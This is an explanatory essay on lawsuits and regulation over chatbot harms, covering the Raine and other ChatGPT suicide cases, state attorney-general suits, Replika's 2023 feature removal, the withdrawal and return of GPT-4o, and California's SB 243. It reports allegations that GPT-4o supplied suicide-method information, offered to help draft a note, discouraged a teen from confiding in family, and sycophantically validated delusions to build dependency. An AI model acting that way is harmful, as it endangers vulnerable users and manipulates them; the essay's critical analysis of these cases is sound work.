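Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn and had come to confide in it. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that GPT-4o gave him information about suicide methods, offered to help him write a note and discouraged him from letting his family see how bad things were.

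According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had evaded its safeguards and broken its terms of use, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT. Both counts could be right, since a message recommending a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. OpenAI gave the court the full conversations under seal, so the public has only the passages each side selected.

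The notoriously flattering update to GPT-4o can't have contributed to Adam's death, because OpenAI released it on April 25, two weeks after he died. The late-March version, which Sam Altman also called too sycophantic, was in use only for about the last two weeks of his life, and by his parents' account the dangerous conversations had begun months earlier. ChatGPT's automatic memory, which OpenAI introduced that April, also came too late to explain most of what happened. ChatGPT could have drawn on its older list of saved notes, but the quoted passages don't show how much those notes affected its replies.

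The current conversation is again the most likely route for learning, especially since OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long chats. Retraining may have contributed more generally, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' preferences, but nobody has connected that training to the replies Adam received.

His parents also blame decisions that had nothing to do with learning from users. They say OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and nobody stepped in. In an amended complaint, they allege that OpenAI once told its models to refuse to discuss suicide, but in May 2024 told them to stay in the conversation. Staying might be right for a frightened person who has nobody else to talk to, but it also gives the conversation more time to go wrong.

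### The cases still in court

The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought Raine and 11 other lawsuits together in San Francisco in February 2026. OpenAI supported the move and Adam's father opposed it. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy notes in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) that five of the eight cases in the original request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

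The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make users dependent by remembering intimate details, using humanlike mannerisms, flattering them and being constantly available. Most of these allegations are about how a chatbot makes people attached. Only the flattery allegation, that ChatGPT mirrored and affirmed users' emotions, is about how users' feelings changed its replies.

In one of the new cases, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, is suing over his death. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The count suggests a fixation, but the order of the messages would be better evidence of its cause, because it would show whether Mathias or the bot introduced the idea and which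 of them kept returning to it.

People other than the user can also be harmed. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits over the deaths, one for each estate. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him.

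State governments are now suing OpenAI too. Florida sued in June 2026, and on October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits that share long passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceptively promising that ChatGPT was safe when it was not, especially for children. The states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. Texas sued the same month, also accusing the company of making a chatbot that is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

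The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, Xinhua reported in *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI said that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

A state might win a deception case by proving that OpenAI's promises were misleading, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The evidence may be more useful than the verdict for understanding how chatbots go wrong. If the states obtain the A/B test results behind GPT-4o, or the ratings from its heaviest users, the states could answer questions that no outside researcher has been able to study.

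### Deaths among hundreds of millions of users

Even if every allegation is true, these cases can't show how often chatbots contribute to deaths, because families sue only when they find the logs, suspect the chatbot and can get a lawyer. The lawsuits leave out deaths where the family never unlocked the phone. They also leave out cases where a chatbot helped, for example by persuading someone to call a friend.

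ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. The worldwide suicide rate is roughly 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, so at that rate about 72,000 of those users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many of them would probably have mentioned their despair to the chatbot. OpenAI estimated in the same month that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

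A few dozen lawsuits therefore can't show whether a chatbot does great harm, little harm or some good. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, about 720 more people would die each year, and nobody could detect the change by counting lawsuits. If it lowered the rate by 1%, the 720 or so people saved each year wouldn't know it had saved them, and the same tragic chat logs would still exist.

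Individual cases have a similar limit. A log can prove that a bot gave a dangerous reply, and a company can be at fault for that reply whatever happened next, but the log can't show what the person would have done with a better bot or none. Chail's case comes closest to showing that, because he had a plan and a weapon before he had a chatbot, but the court still could not say whether he would have carried on alone.

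### Replika's change in February 2023

Users' attachment to a bot can make its bad behavior harder to fix once the company knows about it. Replika was the first large example. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. At about the same time, Replika removed erotic role-play for everyone. People who had treated their companions as partners, some for years, found that the bots now changed the subject when conversations turned sexual.

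Users described the change as a death or a lobotomy, and moderators of the main Replika forum posted links to suicide prevention services. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) reports that many users felt their companion had gone and something else was using its name. The more strongly people felt this, the more they mourned and the less they valued the new version. In surveys for the same project, Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. The grief does seem to have been real, though people who answer a survey about their companion are probably more devoted than most customers.

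In late March, Replika restored role-play for customers who had joined before February 1. Adults who had chosen a romantic partner were not asking for the unwanted advances that reviewers had complained about, so the company could satisfy them without returning to the old behaviour for everyone. It partly did so by excluding new customers, which makes this a less clear case of attached users defeating a safety measure than it first appears.

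Replika had removed a feature users wanted along with one they didn't, without warning. A company that can remove a fault and keep what users love should meet less resistance.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o is a better example of attachment keeping a faulty model in service. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Users protested, many describing the loss of a friend. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers, and Altman promised plenty of notice if the company ever withdrew it. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after two weeks' notice. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day by then, though given ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

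For those six months, people could choose GPT-4o, which, unlike GPT-5.2, had become more dangerous with longer histories in the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues. The people who went out of their way to keep it probably had the longest histories and the strongest bonds. Attachment can therefore lead to worse replies because attached people stay with the worse model, even if attachment doesn't change how any model answers.

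From September 2025, OpenAI reduced the danger by sending some sensitive messages to a safer model, even when the user had selected GPT-4o. Users noticed the change in tone and complained about that too.

OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days, and hardly anyone asked to keep it. GPT-4o itself had been available for 15 months before OpenAI first tried to remove it, which gave people time to become attached to it. Attachment may not fully explain why users reacted differently, because the faults also differed, and the April flattery was obvious to almost everybody. But the comparison does suggest that a fault is easier to correct early. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the coordinated lawsuits arise from the same model that other users were campaigning to save.

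Complaints also give a company a lopsided picture of how a safer model affects its users. People who lose a beloved companion know what they have lost and complain or cancel their subscriptions the same day, while the people the safer model protects don't know that it has protected them. For example, a man whom the old model would have told that he had discovered a new physics gets a sceptical answer instead, and he may well complain too. If the company then makes the next model warmer because of these complaints, users' attachment to the old model will have influenced the new one. OpenAI took such feedback into account for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

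### The users' case for continuity

The people who wanted GPT-4o back had understandable reasons. In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign. Some users had built their work around the model, others regarded it as a companion, and much of the anger was about having no choice. Many had paid for a service and overnight lost the part they valued.

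Safety can also be a reason to keep a companion unchanged. Suddenly losing it may hurt the fragile people the change is supposed to protect. If a company responds to a crisis by making its bot cold, a person in despair may stop talking to it or move to an app with no safeguards. Attached users may also be the first to notice real faults in a replacement bot.

These are good reasons to give users notice, change the model gradually and let people keep their conversations, but much weaker reasons to keep a model that encourages delusions. A developer can often keep a bot warm while changing how it responds to delusions, since Claude Opus 4.5 was both warm and safe with the delusional user that Nicholls and colleagues invented. Users might still reject the changed bot as an impostor, and nobody has tested whether a company could fix a companion this way without causing the grief that followed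 Replika's change.

### Age limits, crisis responses and new laws

Character.AI first responded to Sewell's death with suicide-prevention messages and a separate model for teenagers. In November 2025 it ended open-ended chat for users under 18, after reducing their daily chat time over several weeks. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and later began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. It added a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026.

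California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires a company to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled
- have a published procedure for suicidal users, which includes referring them to a crisis service
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the bot is not human
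- take steps to stop the bot producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

People injured by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. New York has had a similar law since November 2025, which also requires reminders for adults. Neither law restricts how companies train on users' ratings. California's legislators dropped an early proposal to ban unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a companion.

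There is little evidence that the reminders work. When Sewell was using Character.AI, it already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up. On December 18, 2021, Chail told Sarai that it loved him only because of its programming, and it replied, "I'm a robot through and through". A day later it told him their love was real, and he went to Windsor expecting to be with it after death. Both users had the information that the law requires, and they stayed attached. Reminders might still help people who are less deeply involved.

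The evidence on crisis responses is better, though most of it comes from the companies. In October 2025 OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It judged that 91% of the new model's replies met its standards, compared with 77% for the August version. On conversations that involved emotional reliance on ChatGPT, the figure rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI wrote the standards, chose the conversations, and did not track what happened to users. But the large improvement in replies about emotional reliance suggests that a developer can change how a model treats attached users if it decides to measure that.

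Age limits are harder to judge. They should reduce the number of teenagers who talk to companion bots, but a teenager can lie about their age or use another app, and no company has published what happened to the users it excluded. The limits also don't protect adults such as Chail, who was 19.

From July 2027, companies covered by the California law must report each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. A rise in that number could mean that the bots got better at detecting users in danger, or that more users were in danger.
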